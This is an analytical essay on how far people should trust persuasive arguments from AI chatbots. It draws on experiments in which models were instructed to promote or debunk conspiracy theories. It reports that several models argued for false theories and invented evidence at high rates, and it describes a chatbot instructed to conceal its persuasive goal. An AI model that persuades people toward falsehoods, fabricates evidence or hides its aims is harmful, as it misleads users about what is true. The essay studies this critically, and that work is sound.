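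A bigger problem with using the 70 percent as a guide is that the true side was nearly always the side against the conspiracy theory, so the data can't separate the effect of truth from the effect of the official account. In Study 1, about 38 people moved at least 40 points toward a conspiracy theory, and nearly all of them were moving toward something false. The 70 percent is right only for someone who ignores what the argument was about. The fact-checker found 2 true theories for every 91 false ones. Someone who knows this should start from those odds, and multiplying them by 2.3 still gives only a 5 percent chance that the theory is true.

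The remaining calculation uses the model's choice of side. In Study 4, GPT-5.2 promoted conspiracy theories in only 21.4 percent of the conversations in which the researchers told it to. If it always argues for the truth when told to, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.214 = 4.7, and even odds become an 82 percent chance that it is on the true side. The assumption that it always does so is based on GPT-4o, which argued against conspiracy theories in 98 to 99.5 percent of the conversations in which it was told to. A rate of 90 percent would still give a chance of 81 percent.

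The same calculation for the other models shows how unusual GPT-5.2 was. The table uses GPT-4o's measured rate of arguing for the truth when told to, 99.5 percent, and an assumed rate of 100 percent for every other model.

| Model | Argued for the conspiracy theory when told to | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is on the true side, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4.7 | 82% |
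| GPT-4o with truth constraint | 85% | 1.2 | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 1.1 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 1.0 | 51% |

These figures apply when someone has told the model to argue for a claim and the listener is wondering whether that claim is true. She learns more from GPT-5.2 if its instructions were equally likely to favor either side, because it often switches sides. When told to argue for a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory 62.5 percent of the time. If it were assigned the true side in 100 conversations and the false side in another 100, it would argue for the truth in about 162 and for the falsehood in about 21. The side it argued for would then have an 88 percent chance of being true, a ratio of 7.6 to 1.

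A reader can't apply these ratios to other subjects. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. Claude's refusals are therefore informative on those subjects, but Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories nearly every time.

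### Premises that anyone can check

The likelihood ratio of 1 applies to meeting an argument, but not to the facts in it once someone has verified them. Suppose a chatbot argues to a driver that a bridge is unsafe and cites an inspection report. If she finds the report on the highway agency's website and reads that inspectors found cracks in a main beam, the cracks are evidence about the bridge whoever told her about them, even a contractor who wants the repair job.

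Until a person checks a premise, she can rely on it only as much as on its source, and sources vary widely in accuracy. In Study 4, where the instructions allowed the models to invent evidence, the automated fact-checker rated 3.6 percent of the claims GPT-5.2 made to promote a conspiracy theory as false. The figure was 40.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1 percent for Grok 4 and 88.6 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A person talking to either of the last two would have been right more often if she had assumed that any given claim was false.

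If a conclusion follows strictly from premises a reader has verified, she can ignore the source. A geometry proof from a liar is as good as one from a mathematician, provided she can follow each step. But the premises of most arguments about the world only make the conclusion more likely, and other facts can make it unlikely again, so it matters which facts the source left out.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands on heads 70 percent of the time, and someone truthfully reports five tosses that came up heads. If those were the only tosses, the result is 5.4 times as likely with the biased coin, and the chance that the coin is biased rises from 50 to 84 percent. Now suppose the person tossed the coin ten times and reported only five of the heads. A fair coin gives at least five heads in ten tosses 62 percent of the time, and the biased coin does so 95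 percent of the time. Five heads are then only 1.5 times as likely to be available to report with the biased coin, and the chance that it is biased rises only to 60 percent. With twenty tosses, either coin almost always gives at least five heads, so the same five reports are almost no evidence of bias.

A language model that argues for a conspiracy theory has something like the twenty tosses, because it can draw on a huge number of facts, and a few suggestive ones exist for almost any theory. Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion, and suspect that the two are only weakly related.

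A reader can correct for this by asking how easily a capable advocate could have found this many suggestive facts if the claim were false. For the five heads, the answer depends on the number of tosses, which the reports don't include. Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), gives the example of an argument that a university was wrong to revoke an honorary degree. The advocate will cite admirable things the recipient has said and done, and a reader may accept them all. To judge the argument, she would also need to know whether the advocate left out anything damaging, and she can't learn that by studying the argument itself.

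An advocate's selection of facts can also count against a claim. If the advocate has every reason to make a strong case and plenty of facts to choose from, but offers only a few weak ones, there probably weren't any better.

### Keeping a belief against an argument one can't fault

Fantl, a philosopher at the University of Calgary, goes further than Alexander. He thinks people can sometimes still know that a claim is true, even a controversial one, after they have spent time with an argument against it, found every step compelling and failed to expose a flaw. He says they should then be closed-minded toward the argument, by which he means unwilling to lower their confidence because of it.

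Nobody should stop believing that things move because they can't find the flaw in Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible, or start believing in magic because they can't explain how a rabbit got into a hat. Fantl applies the same reasoning to disputed matters such as vaccination, global warming and who shot John F. Kennedy.

Fantl's reasoning is close to a likelihood-ratio argument. An argument that seems flawless is weak evidence for its conclusion if it would be unsurprising for an argument with a false conclusion to seem flawless too. Under his Principle of Expertise, this is often the case when the argument uses methods or kinds of evidence that the reader doesn't know well. Fantl says he is "the perfect dupe" for statistical studies offered as evidence of psychic powers, because he couldn't spot what was wrong with them.

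Oddly, this means an amateur may have less reason than an expert to change her mind when she finds no fault in an argument. Suppose both are 95 percent sure that a claim is false, so the odds against it are 19 to 1, and both would find no fault in 90 percent of the sound arguments on the subject. The amateur would also miss the fault in 60 percent of the misleading ones. An argument that seems flawless to her should therefore divide the odds against the claim by only 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, which leaves her 93 percent sure that it is false. The expert would miss the fault in only 5 percent of misleading arguments, so an argument that seems flawless to him should divide the odds by 90 ÷ 5 = 18. The odds fall to 19 to 18, and he should be almost undecided.

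The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne questions this in *Let Me Think About It More* (2024). As Fantl describes the objection in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), an amateur could reason that an expert who found the argument flawless ought to become less confident, so she should too. Fantl answers that the argument would look worrying to her in any case, since she doesn't really understand it, and she can presume that an expert would find the mistake. He agrees that things change if she learns that an expert looked and found none. Given the numbers above, Fantl is right. The expert should become less confident because he would probably have caught a mistake, and the amateur can't rely on the skill of an expert who hasn't seen the argument.

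The persuasion experiments support the Principle of Expertise. In the British study that pitted AI against expert persuaders, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. But Fantl lets people ignore an argument only if they know they are right, and most participants in the bunking experiments had chosen theories they were unsure about. For them, a ratio of 1 was a reason to stay unsure, not to dismiss the theory.

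Fantl's position also raises an old puzzle about dogmatism, which philosophers credit to Saul Kripke and Gilbert Harman. Suppose I know that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone. Then any argument that he had help has a false conclusion, so it is misleading. I should disregard evidence I know is misleading. It seems to follow that once I know something, I may ignore anything said against it, which can't be right.

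Harman's answer was that new evidence can destroy the knowledge. I may know today that Oswald acted alone, but if a signed order turns up tomorrow, I may no longer know it, and then I am not entitled to disregard the order. Fantl agrees that this can happen, but he thinks knowledge often survives an argument one can't fault, and in those cases he accepts the dogmatic conclusion.

Someone who thinks in odds can get most of what Fantl wants without a rule that tells her to disregard misleading arguments. If she is 99 percent sure of something and hears a clever argument against it with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, she should still be 98.5 percent sure, which is hardly different from ignoring the argument. If an expert she trusts has tried and failed to fault the argument, and the ratio is 18, she should be about 85 percent sure, whereas the rule would leave her at 99 percent. Fantl would reply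 that this treats knowledge as only a high probability, and that a person who knows an argument is misleading has no reason to give it any weight. But people who are wrong also feel that they know, so reasoning with odds is safer.

### Arguments of unknown origin

Fantl considers whether someone may discount an argument because of who makes it. He is inclined to discount a seemingly flawless argument that smoking is harmless if everyone convinced of this is paid by tobacco companies, but he says he has no decisive case for doing so. Multiplying the two ratios provides part of that case. A paid advocate takes whichever side he is paid to take, so his choice of side is no evidence, and the strength of his argument as evidence depends only on the reader's ability to catch his mistakes. If she can't catch mistakes on that subject, his argument has a ratio of 1.

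Suppose a chatbot's argument moves a reader from 50 to 80 percent confidence in a claim, and she then learns that the chatbot would have argued just as well for the other side if its operator had chosen that. She should go back to 50 percent, not down to 20, because she has lost her justification for the increase without getting any evidence that the claim is false. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat.

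*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, extends this from single arguments to argument in general. It predicts that within our lifetimes AI will be far more persuasive than people, and considers it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. It claims that once highly persuasive AI-generated arguments are common, they will undermine our grounds for any belief we form through argument.

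A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose careful human writers leave a reader with unrefuted arguments for 40 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones. That is a ratio of 4, so an unrefuted argument raises the probability that a claim is true from 50 percent to 80 percent. A chatbot that will argue anything leaves her with unrefuted arguments for 40 percent of both. If half of what she reads comes from the chatbot and she can't tell which half, she will meet unrefuted arguments for 40 percent of true claims and 25 percent of false ones. The ratio falls to 1.6, and an unrefuted argument now raises the probability from 50 percent to only 62 percent. If the chatbot writes nine tenths of what she reads, it rises to only 52 percent. An unsigned argument is worth much less to her, even though the careful writers are as good as before, because she can't tell which arguments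 are theirs.

The chatbot in this example is only as persuasive as the human writers are when they are right, but it does damage because it is equally persuasive when the claim is false. In the bunking experiments, GPT-4o was already nearly as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. An extremely persuasive AI that argued only for true claims would instead make unsigned arguments more trustworthy.

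But the defeat is less general than the paper suggests, because it applies only to arguments whose source the reader can't identify and whose premises she can't check. A signed article by someone with a reputation for accuracy keeps its ratio of 4, however much the chatbot writes, as long as nobody can forge the signature.

McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, argues that it is not irrational to change your mind in response to good arguments from an AI, because you are updating on new evidence. Judging an argument's factual claims often means judging the credibility of whoever makes them, but people lie and get things wrong too, so McKenna sees no reason to trust AI less than people unless it is typically much less reliable.

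This defense assumes that the people who run the AI are using it to give genuine reasons for conclusions they endorse. McKenna states this assumption and sets bad actors aside, but a person in a chat usually can't see the operator's instructions, so she can't use them to check whether the assumption holds. Asking whether AI in general is as reliable as people is also too broad, because the same model can be reliable or unreliable depending on its operator's instructions, as GPT-4o was with and without the truth constraint.

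McKenna's own worry applies even if every operator is honest. McKenna compares AI, which will argue for nearly any conclusion on request, to the sophists of ancient Greece, who argued cases for hire whether or not they believed them. To think well about an issue, people need a representative sample of the arguments on all sides. A few companies could produce so many arguments for the conclusions they favor that people would rarely see arguments for any others. This is the twenty-tosses problem on the scale of a whole society. Even if each argument were sound as far as it goes, readers would be misled because the selection they saw was unrepresentative.

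People seem able to weigh a source and an argument together when they know something about the source. For *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (2025), Karabelnicoff and Madsen showed 232 professionals emails in which one employee advised another, and asked how likely the second was to follow the advice. Estimates were about 21 points higher for reliable senders than for unreliable ones, and about 19 points higher for strong arguments than for weak ones. The words "Edited by ChatGPT" lowered estimates by about 7 points, but the sender's reliability and the strength of the argument mattered as much as before. However, the participants were predicting someone else's behavior, and they had descriptions of who was trustworthy, which someone talking to a chatbot with hidden instructions lacks.

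### The danger of protecting one's mistakes

People who discount every argument they can't answer will keep their false beliefs along with their true ones. If the 2024 participants had done this, they would have kept believing that the moon landings were faked. Fantl opens his book with a passage from Bertrand Russell, who concedes that open-mindedness has limits in theory but says he would nearly always recommend it in practice, because people have too little of it.

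Fantl's answer to the problem of people wrongly thinking they know something is that a true rule can be dangerous when someone misjudges whether it applies. Pulling the trigger of an empty gun is safe, and that is true even though people have shot others with guns they wrongly thought were empty. This defends the rule but doesn't help a person who can't tell whether her gun is loaded. Fantl admits that he says little in his book about how to recognize when one knows something.

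It is better to discount an argument according to its source than to discount every argument equally. Suppose a woman gives a true claim only a 20 percent chance, and GPT-5.2 argues for it. With GPT-5.2's ratio of 4.7, she should move to about 54 percent. If she treats GPT-5.2 as a source that will argue for anything, she stays at 20 percent and keeps doubting a true claim. If Grok 4 argued for the claim instead, its ratio of 1.1 means she should move to only about 21 percent, so she would lose almost nothing by ignoring which side it took.

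How much people lose by never letting a chatbot change their minds also depends on how many of the chatbots they talk to work for someone who doesn't care about the truth. In Study 1, half did, by design. Refusing to move would have prevented both the debunking group's 12.1-point move toward the truth and the bunking group's 13.6-point move away from it, so it would have made little difference overall. If only one chatbot in ten were bunking, people who refused to move would miss a 12.1-point improvement nine times for every 13.6-point harm they avoided. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it surely differs between general-purpose assistants and chatbots on campaign websites.

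The discount also has to apply to arguments for what one already believes. A man who thinks the moon landings were faked may have got the idea from videos whose makers would have defended any theory that drew viewers. If he dismisses an argument because the chatbot making it could have argued either side, he has the same reason to give up the confidence the videos gave him. Applied evenly, the discount weakens any false belief that rests on clever arguments from such sources. It doesn't correct mistakes absorbed in other ways, such as from parents or from what everyone around them took for granted, so people still need facts they can check for those.

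## From settled questions to trust in general

The likelihood ratios don't support trusting a chatbot's arguments on other subjects just because it can talk people out of false beliefs, though that is an easy lesson to draw from the debunking experiments. The researchers don't go that far, but some of their advice leans that way. In Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Costello said the results gave cause for optimism about people's willingness to update their beliefs when shown good arguments. He also told the university that people could use the debunking chatbot to find their own blind spots, or as an "external mediator" in a dispute.

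Rand was more guarded when an interviewer asked him, in The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026), whether people should ask commercial chatbots about conspiracy theories. He said most evaluations he had seen found the chatbots' information pretty good, but the chatbots also aim to give answers people like, and someone may have instructed them not to be accurate or neutral.

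The step from debunking to general trust takes four premises:

1. Conversations with an AI moved people from false beliefs toward true ones.
2. They moved because the AI gave them good evidence.
3. The AI had good evidence to give because it is good at finding out which side is right.
4. An AI that can do this for conspiracy theories can do it for other questions.

If all four hold, a person who can't refute an AI's argument should usually believe its conclusion.

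The experiments support the claim that beliefs moved toward the truth, and the correction to the 2024 data doesn't seem to have changed that. They only partly support the claim that good evidence changed people's minds. Belief didn't fall when researchers told the model to leave out the evidence, but models that were free to invent evidence raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they lowered it when arguing against them. People respond to what looks like good evidence, but whether it is good depends on the AI being honest and arguing for the right side. In the debunking experiments, the researchers chose the side.

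### Who chose the side

The model in the 2024 study did not have to work out whether a conspiracy theory was true. The researchers instructed it to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing in conspiracy theories," and they later reused this wording almost unchanged. They had picked a kind of claim that experts reject, so they knew which answer to count as correct.

That choice also made the model's task easier. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that conspiracy theories are particularly vulnerable to evidence because most are "highly implausible and just don't make sense," so people find the truth more sensible once they hear it. On many other questions, the wrong answer is plausible too. *Human-AI dialogue research*, by Rand, Pennycook and Costello, lists four studies of conspiracy theories and then one on climate change skepticism, another subject on which experts largely agree.

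The researchers also limited the standard experiment to people who rated a conspiracy theory at 50 or above, so nearly every participant held a false belief. Suppose a chatbot had no idea which claims were true and simply argued, very well, against whatever a person believed. With theories like those in the bunking studies, it would be right 91 times for every 2 times it was wrong, and a debunking experiment would show it moving people toward the truth. If it then talked to people whose beliefs were true half the time, it would be just as persuasive but wrong half the time. Dollman experienced something like this when the debunking chatbot argued against his mild opinion about ketogenic diets.

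A debunking experiment will therefore come out much the same whether the model can find the truth or can only argue for the side it was given, so the result is almost no evidence that AI is good at finding the truth. It is strong evidence for the narrower claim that a model can persuasively present what experts already know to someone who doesn't believe it.

### What a model answers when nobody picks its side

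The best reply to this is that a model will usually choose the right side by itself on questions that experts have settled. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes these systems as, in effect, "a means of querying humanity's collective knowledge." A model learns from what people have written, including a great deal by experts, so its own answer to a settled question will often be the experts' answer. Believing it is a way of deferring to experts, as Alexander did about ancient history.

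Some tests that don't assign the AI a side support this. For *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to chatbots and search engines. The popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and they repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot will probably use a search engine, so a chatbot can deserve some trust without being perfect.

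The debunking experiments add to this case. A fact-checker found 127 of 128 claims in the 2024 sample true. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against conspiracy theories even when the researchers told it to promote them, so the truth partly determines which side at least one model argues. And if people change their minds only when they get evidence, a model that is usually accurate will usually move them toward the truth. Someone who asks a good model with no hidden instructions an open question about a famous conspiracy theory should mostly believe the answer.

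Chatbots do better on famous settled questions than on those that fewer people write about. Costello and colleagues quote a review that found fears of ChatGPT as a "bullshit generator" had not come true, "at least when discussing high-profile and heavily discussed scientific issues."

Voting rules are an example. In October 2026, before the American midterm elections, researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven major AI products. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9 percent of the answers about how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot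 on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic replied that the researchers had done some of the testing through a programming interface where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with ones from Claude's website and found similar results.

A voter registration deadline is a settled fact that anyone can look up. But few people write about the deadline in one congressional district, and it changes from one election to the next.

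Health questions follow a similar pattern. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots about subjects that attract misinformation, and two experts rated the answers (HealthDay, 2026). They judged 49.6 percent problematic and 19.6 percent highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where official guidance is plentiful, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Companies have since replaced those models, so the overall rate is probably out of date. But the ranking of subjects fits the idea that a model is most reliable where experts have written the most.

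### Real conspiracies

The 2024 result for real conspiracies bears more directly on whether the model could tell true from false. The 1.2 percent of participants who named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, kept believing in it. If the model had only been a skilled advocate, it should have talked them out of that belief, since it had the same instructions for every participant.

But the group was only about 25 people, 1.2 percent of a sample of about 2,100, and perhaps 15 of them discussed their theory with the model. If individual changes had a standard deviation of about 17 points, as in the health study by Ballot and colleagues, the average change for 15 people would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The result makes it unlikely that the model lowered belief in real conspiracies as much as in false ones, where the gap was 12 to 17 points, but it can't rule out an effect half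 as large.

It is also unclear why belief held up. The model may have conceded that MK Ultra happened, which would be a reason to trust its choice of side, or it may have argued against MK Ultra and failed, which would suggest that people can be trusted to see through a bad argument. MK Ultra is also a settled question, although in this case the conspiracy was real. The government admitted to the experiments long ago, so a model can get the answer right by repeating what historians have written.

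The 2024 data have since been corrected, and the small result showing that belief in true conspiracies survived has yet to be confirmed. The corrected archive includes one new analysis that separates responses by whether the conspiracy is true and another that separates them by how plausible it is. Neither the archive's documentation nor the revised abstract gives the results, since Costello and colleagues use them to describe the data and the main findings. The notice in *Science*, as Phelan summarized it, doesn't mention this check either. A group of 25 could change a good deal, given that the repeat experiment alone lost 207 people.

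### Two shootings in the news

When the 2024 study came out, the psychologists Bence Bago and Jean-François Bonnefon wrote a commentary on it in *Science*. They named new conspiracy theories as a possible limit of the method, NZ Herald reported, because a model can't draw on years of rebuttals to a theory that is a few days old. Costello, Rand and colleagues tested this limit with their experiments after the attempt on Donald Trump's life and the killing of Charlie Kirk. An early version of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold* covered only the Trump shooting. The version with both experiments has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to New Atlas.

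The researchers followed the standard procedure but added a fact sheet as a second comparison. Half of the participants spoke for at least five rounds with Google's Gemini, which was instructed to argue them out of conspiracy theories about the event. A quarter read the sheet, and a quarter had the usual unrelated chat. The analysis covers the 1,514 people whose answers suggested they believed, or might believe, in a conspiracy.

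| | Trump, 2024 | Kirk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 472 | 1,042 |
| Time since the shooting | 3 to 11 days | 6 to 8 days |
| Fall in belief, compared with the unrelated chat | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
| Fall in belief, compared with the fact sheet | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Rise in trust in the official explanation, compared with the unrelated chat | 2.4 points (not significant) | 5.1 points |

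The fact sheet lowered belief by only about 1 point more than the unrelated chat did. An effect that close to zero makes ratios unstable, including Cornell University's figure, cited by New Atlas, that the chatbot was five to seven times as effective as the sheet. More people also quit the debunking conversations. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left them, compared with 3 in the unrelated chat and none who had the fact sheet. Under the harshest assumptions about the people who left, the chatbot's advantage over the fact sheet could be zero in the Trump experiment but remained in the Kirk experiment.

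The effect was about half as large as in most experiments on older theories, but Gemini still changed beliefs about events that investigators did not yet understand. Neither version of the model could have learned about the shootings in training, so the researchers put facts from major news organizations into its instructions. They listed what reporters had confirmed and which rumors investigators had already refuted, and they marked the open questions, such as the gunman's motive, so that the model wouldn't claim to know the answers. This list was the model's only source about the event in the Trump experiment, while in the Kirk experiment it could also search the web to verify facts.

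After the Trump shooting, the model urged caution more than usual, and the share of its sentences that used facts or logic was 9.7 percentage points lower than in dialogues about old conspiracy theories. After Kirk's killing, when more was known about the suspect, it argued much as it did about old theories.

"Nobody has good evidence of a plot yet" is a sound argument in the first week, whether or not there was a plot. It should move a convinced person toward uncertainty, but it gives someone who is already uncertain no reason to change their estimate. The sample included both convinced and uncertain people. In the Trump experiment, people whose answers a classifier had marked "maybe" rated the chance of a cover-up at 48.5 on average.

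Participants also rated their belief that "hidden or undisclosed factors" were behind the shooting, and these ratings fell by about 7.6 points in both experiments. A week after the Trump shooting, the FBI was still examining the gunman's phone, nobody knew his motive, and officials had not explained how he got onto the roof. Some facts were certainly undisclosed, so the lower ratings may have been less accurate.

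The debunking conversation also seems to have changed how people saw an event the model had never mentioned. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a gunman hiding on Trump's property, and 270 of the original believers answered a survey about it. Those who had talked with the debunking model had about half the odds of expecting the truth about the new case to stay hidden from most people. The conversation had given them no evidence about that case, so they must have applied a general caution about conspiracy theories, which would have misled them if this one had been real. The effect may not be reliable, because when the researchers ran a similar follow-up after Kirk's killing, about a shooting at a church in Michigan, they found no difference in beliefs about the shooting.

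It was important that the researchers described the killing in the model's instructions. Even so, the model told people in 34 conversations that Charlie Kirk had not been murdered. Only 7 of these conversations were with people in the main analysis, and the researchers kept them in. Ordinary chatbots had no such instructions. According to a Gulfshore Business report written while the gunman was still at large, thousands of social media posts wrongly named a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto as the killer, and false conclusions of this kind often turn up later in chatbots' answers.

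These experiments show that the method can work on facts that are not yet settled, provided that careful people have first sorted the known from the unknown, but not that the model can do the sorting. The researchers also chose which side the model argued before anyone could be sure it was right. If investigators had later found accomplices, the same 7-point drop would have moved participants away from the truth. The researchers acknowledge that some unfolding events may be actual conspiracies, and write that one would hope debunking would fail in those cases, at least where evidence of the plot is available. Such evidence is often unavailable in the first week after a real plot.

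### Unsettled facts, policies and moral questions

The further a question is from the settled facts of the debunking experiments, the fewer of the four premises carry over.

An unsettled question of fact has an answer, but nobody can look it up. A model can still report which parts are known, and becoming less sure of an unsupported view is probably an improvement. But if the model argues for one answer, it is making a prediction, and its accuracy about the moon landings is weak evidence of how good its predictions are.

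Policy questions have the same problem, and a model could also get every fact about a higher minimum wage right without showing that the policy is a good one. In the British political study, accuracy fell as persuasion rose, so 127 true claims out of 128 in the debunking study is a poor guide to what a campaign's chatbot will tell a voter.

Accuracy can hardly be a basis for trusting models on moral dilemmas. Trust would have to rest on something else, such as consistency, which van Nuenen's results show models often lack. People's agreement with a model isn't a sign that its reasons were good either, since they followed recommendations without reasons about as readily. A person may still learn from a model's moral argument if she recognizes that it raises a point she had missed, but then she is relying on her own judgment of that point, not on the model's success with conspiracy theories.

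### An experiment on open questions

An experiment could support trust in AI arguments on unsettled facts if it used questions whose answers nobody knows during the conversation but everyone will know later. Examples are whether a bill will pass by a certain date, whether a drug will beat a placebo in a trial already under way, and whether a published finding will hold up when another laboratory repeats the work. The researchers would fix a selection rule in advance and use every question that met it, so that they couldn't favor questions that are easy for a model. They would also have to avoid questions that may never be answered, such as the gunman's motive in the Trump shooting, which was still unclear more than a year later.

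The model would receive the question without a side, decide which answer was more likely, and argue for it. Participants would give a probability before and after. A second group would talk to the same model assigned to a random side, and a third would read only the model's verdict, without an argument. If people moved as far toward a random side as toward the side the model chose, their own judgment of the arguments would not be helping them, and any benefit would come from the model's choice. If the verdict alone helped people as much as the full conversation, the arguments would not be helping either.

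Once the answers were known, researchers could score each probability by its squared distance from the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Suppose a woman gives a bill a 50 percent chance of passing and the model persuades her to say 63, a shift of about the size that a debunking dialogue produces. If the bill passes, her error falls from 0.25 to 0.137. If it fails, her error rises to 0.397. On average, her error falls only if the model is right more than 56.5 percent of the time. A model that moved her 30 points would have to be right more than 65 percent of the time, so a more persuasive model must be more accurate to help her.

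The number of questions would matter more than the number of participants. If the model picked the right answer to 65 percent of 50 questions, its true rate could be anywhere from about 52 to 78 percent, a range that extends below the 56.5 percent threshold. With 200 questions, the range would narrow to about 58 to 72 percent, all of it above the threshold. A study in which ten thousand people discussed ten questions would measure very precisely how far a model moves people, but would provide almost no information about whether it moves them toward the right answer.

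A good result would apply only to that model, with those instructions, on questions of that kind. An operator could instruct the same model to argue for one side the next day. The method also can't extend to whether a minimum wage is worth its costs or whether to push the stranger off the bridge, because no later event will show which answer is right.

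## Defenses, and what each one costs

People who use chatbots need some policy for arguments they can't answer. They can accept whatever persuades them, ignore every argument that comes from an AI, or believe some chatbots more than others. The bunking experiments give a rough estimate of the downsides of each policy.

### When accepting everything pays off

In Study 1 of those experiments, the conversations moved people an average of 12.1 points toward the truth when the model was debunking and 13.6 points away from it when the model was bunking. Suppose a person always moves by those amounts, and let *p* be the chance that the AI's operator has put it on the true side. She gains on average when

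*p* × 12.1 > (1 − *p*) × 13.6

This holds when *p* is above 13.6 ÷ (12.1 + 13.6) = 0.53, so the AI has to argue for the true side a little more than half the time. Under the truth constraint, the shifts were 10.98 and 4.55 points, and the break-even point falls to 4.55 ÷ (10.98 + 4.55) = 0.29. She would then benefit on average even if operators had the model argue for the false side two times in three.

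Costello and colleagues also published the shifts for the newer models in Study 4, which allow the same calculation.

| Model | Toward the truth when debunking | Away from the truth when bunking | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 12.1 points | 13.6 points | 53% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 12.9 points | 11.9 points | 48% |
| GPT-4o with truth constraint | 11.0 points | 4.6 points | 29% |
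| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 points | 23.2 points | 58% |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 points | 20.9 points | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 points | 16.1 points | 39% |

GPT-5.2 has no break-even point because belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 14.0 points even when the researchers told the model to promote the theory. The other break-even points are imprecise. Judging from the published margins of error, the first could be anywhere from 48 to 58 percent, the truth-constrained one from 19 to 40 percent, and Gemini's from 30 to 48 percent.

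The numbers may not apply to firm opinions or other subjects, because participants were unsure about a conspiracy theory and nearly all the theories were false. The bunking experiments also had no control group, so the calculation assumes that these beliefs would otherwise have stayed the same. If they would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, the 53 percent becomes 58.

The most important assumption is that errors in both directions are equally bad and that every point counts equally. Large errors count for more when researchers score a belief by its squared distance from the truth. Under that scoring, someone who starts at 55 and moves by the average amounts needs the AI to be right 59 percent of the time in Study 1 and 32 percent under the truth constraint. If being misled does three times as much harm as an equal correction does good, which is plausible for a belief about vaccines, the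 thresholds rise to 77 and 55 percent.

### Ignoring, halving and choosing

A person who ignores every AI argument avoids being misled but also misses accurate corrections. A more moderate policy is to discount every AI argument by half. The table gives the average movement toward the truth per conversation under each policy, using the shifts from Study 1.

| How often the AI is on the true side | Accept everything | Discount everything by half | Ignore everything |
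|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −7.2 points | −3.6 points | 0 |
| 50% | −0.8 points | −0.4 points | 0 |
| 75% | +5.7 points | +2.8 points | 0 |
| 90% | +9.5 points | +4.8 points | 0 |

Discounting everything the AI says by half shrinks the gains and losses in the same proportion, so the break-even point stays at 53 percent. To do better, a person has to change their beliefs less when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

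She can do that by sorting the sources. Suppose half of her conversations are with an assistant that is on the true side 90 percent of the time, and half are with a company's sales chatbot that is on the true side 25 percent of the time. She gains an average of 1.2 points per conversation if she accepts everything, and 4.8 if she accepts the assistant's arguments and ignores the sales chatbot's. But if the sales chatbot were on the true side half the time, accepting everything would gain her 4.4 points, so sorting would barely help. Sorting is worthwhile when some sources are on the true side much less than half the time, and it works only if she can tell which ones they are.

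### Labels that identify the AI

Regulators have mostly tried to help by requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required this of chatbot providers since 2 August 2026.

Knowing that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to change how much it persuades. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favor of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They credited the message to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The increase with the AI label was 0.1 points larger than with no label and 1.0 points smaller than with the human label, and neither difference was statistically significant.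 Most people believed the labels, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. However, the message persuaded older participants about 3 points less when it was labeled as AI-written than when it was labeled as human-written.

Earlier research had suggested that labels would matter more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that people are often more skeptical of text labeled as AI-written. But in one of the experiments it covers, participants who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent, yet were just as willing to use the advice.

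### Disclosing what the chatbot is for

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, compares a label with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, the researchers had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot running on one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. In each conversation, it argued for one of 60 policies, using the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. The researchers chose policies on which people's views had shifted a lot in that study. They told all participants that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation.

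A third of the participants saw no disclosure. Another third saw a card and a banner stating that they were talking to an AI. The rest saw a version of the card that also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its goal of changing their opinion, and its actual instructions, including one not to reveal that goal. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and its software had no information about who had seen which card.

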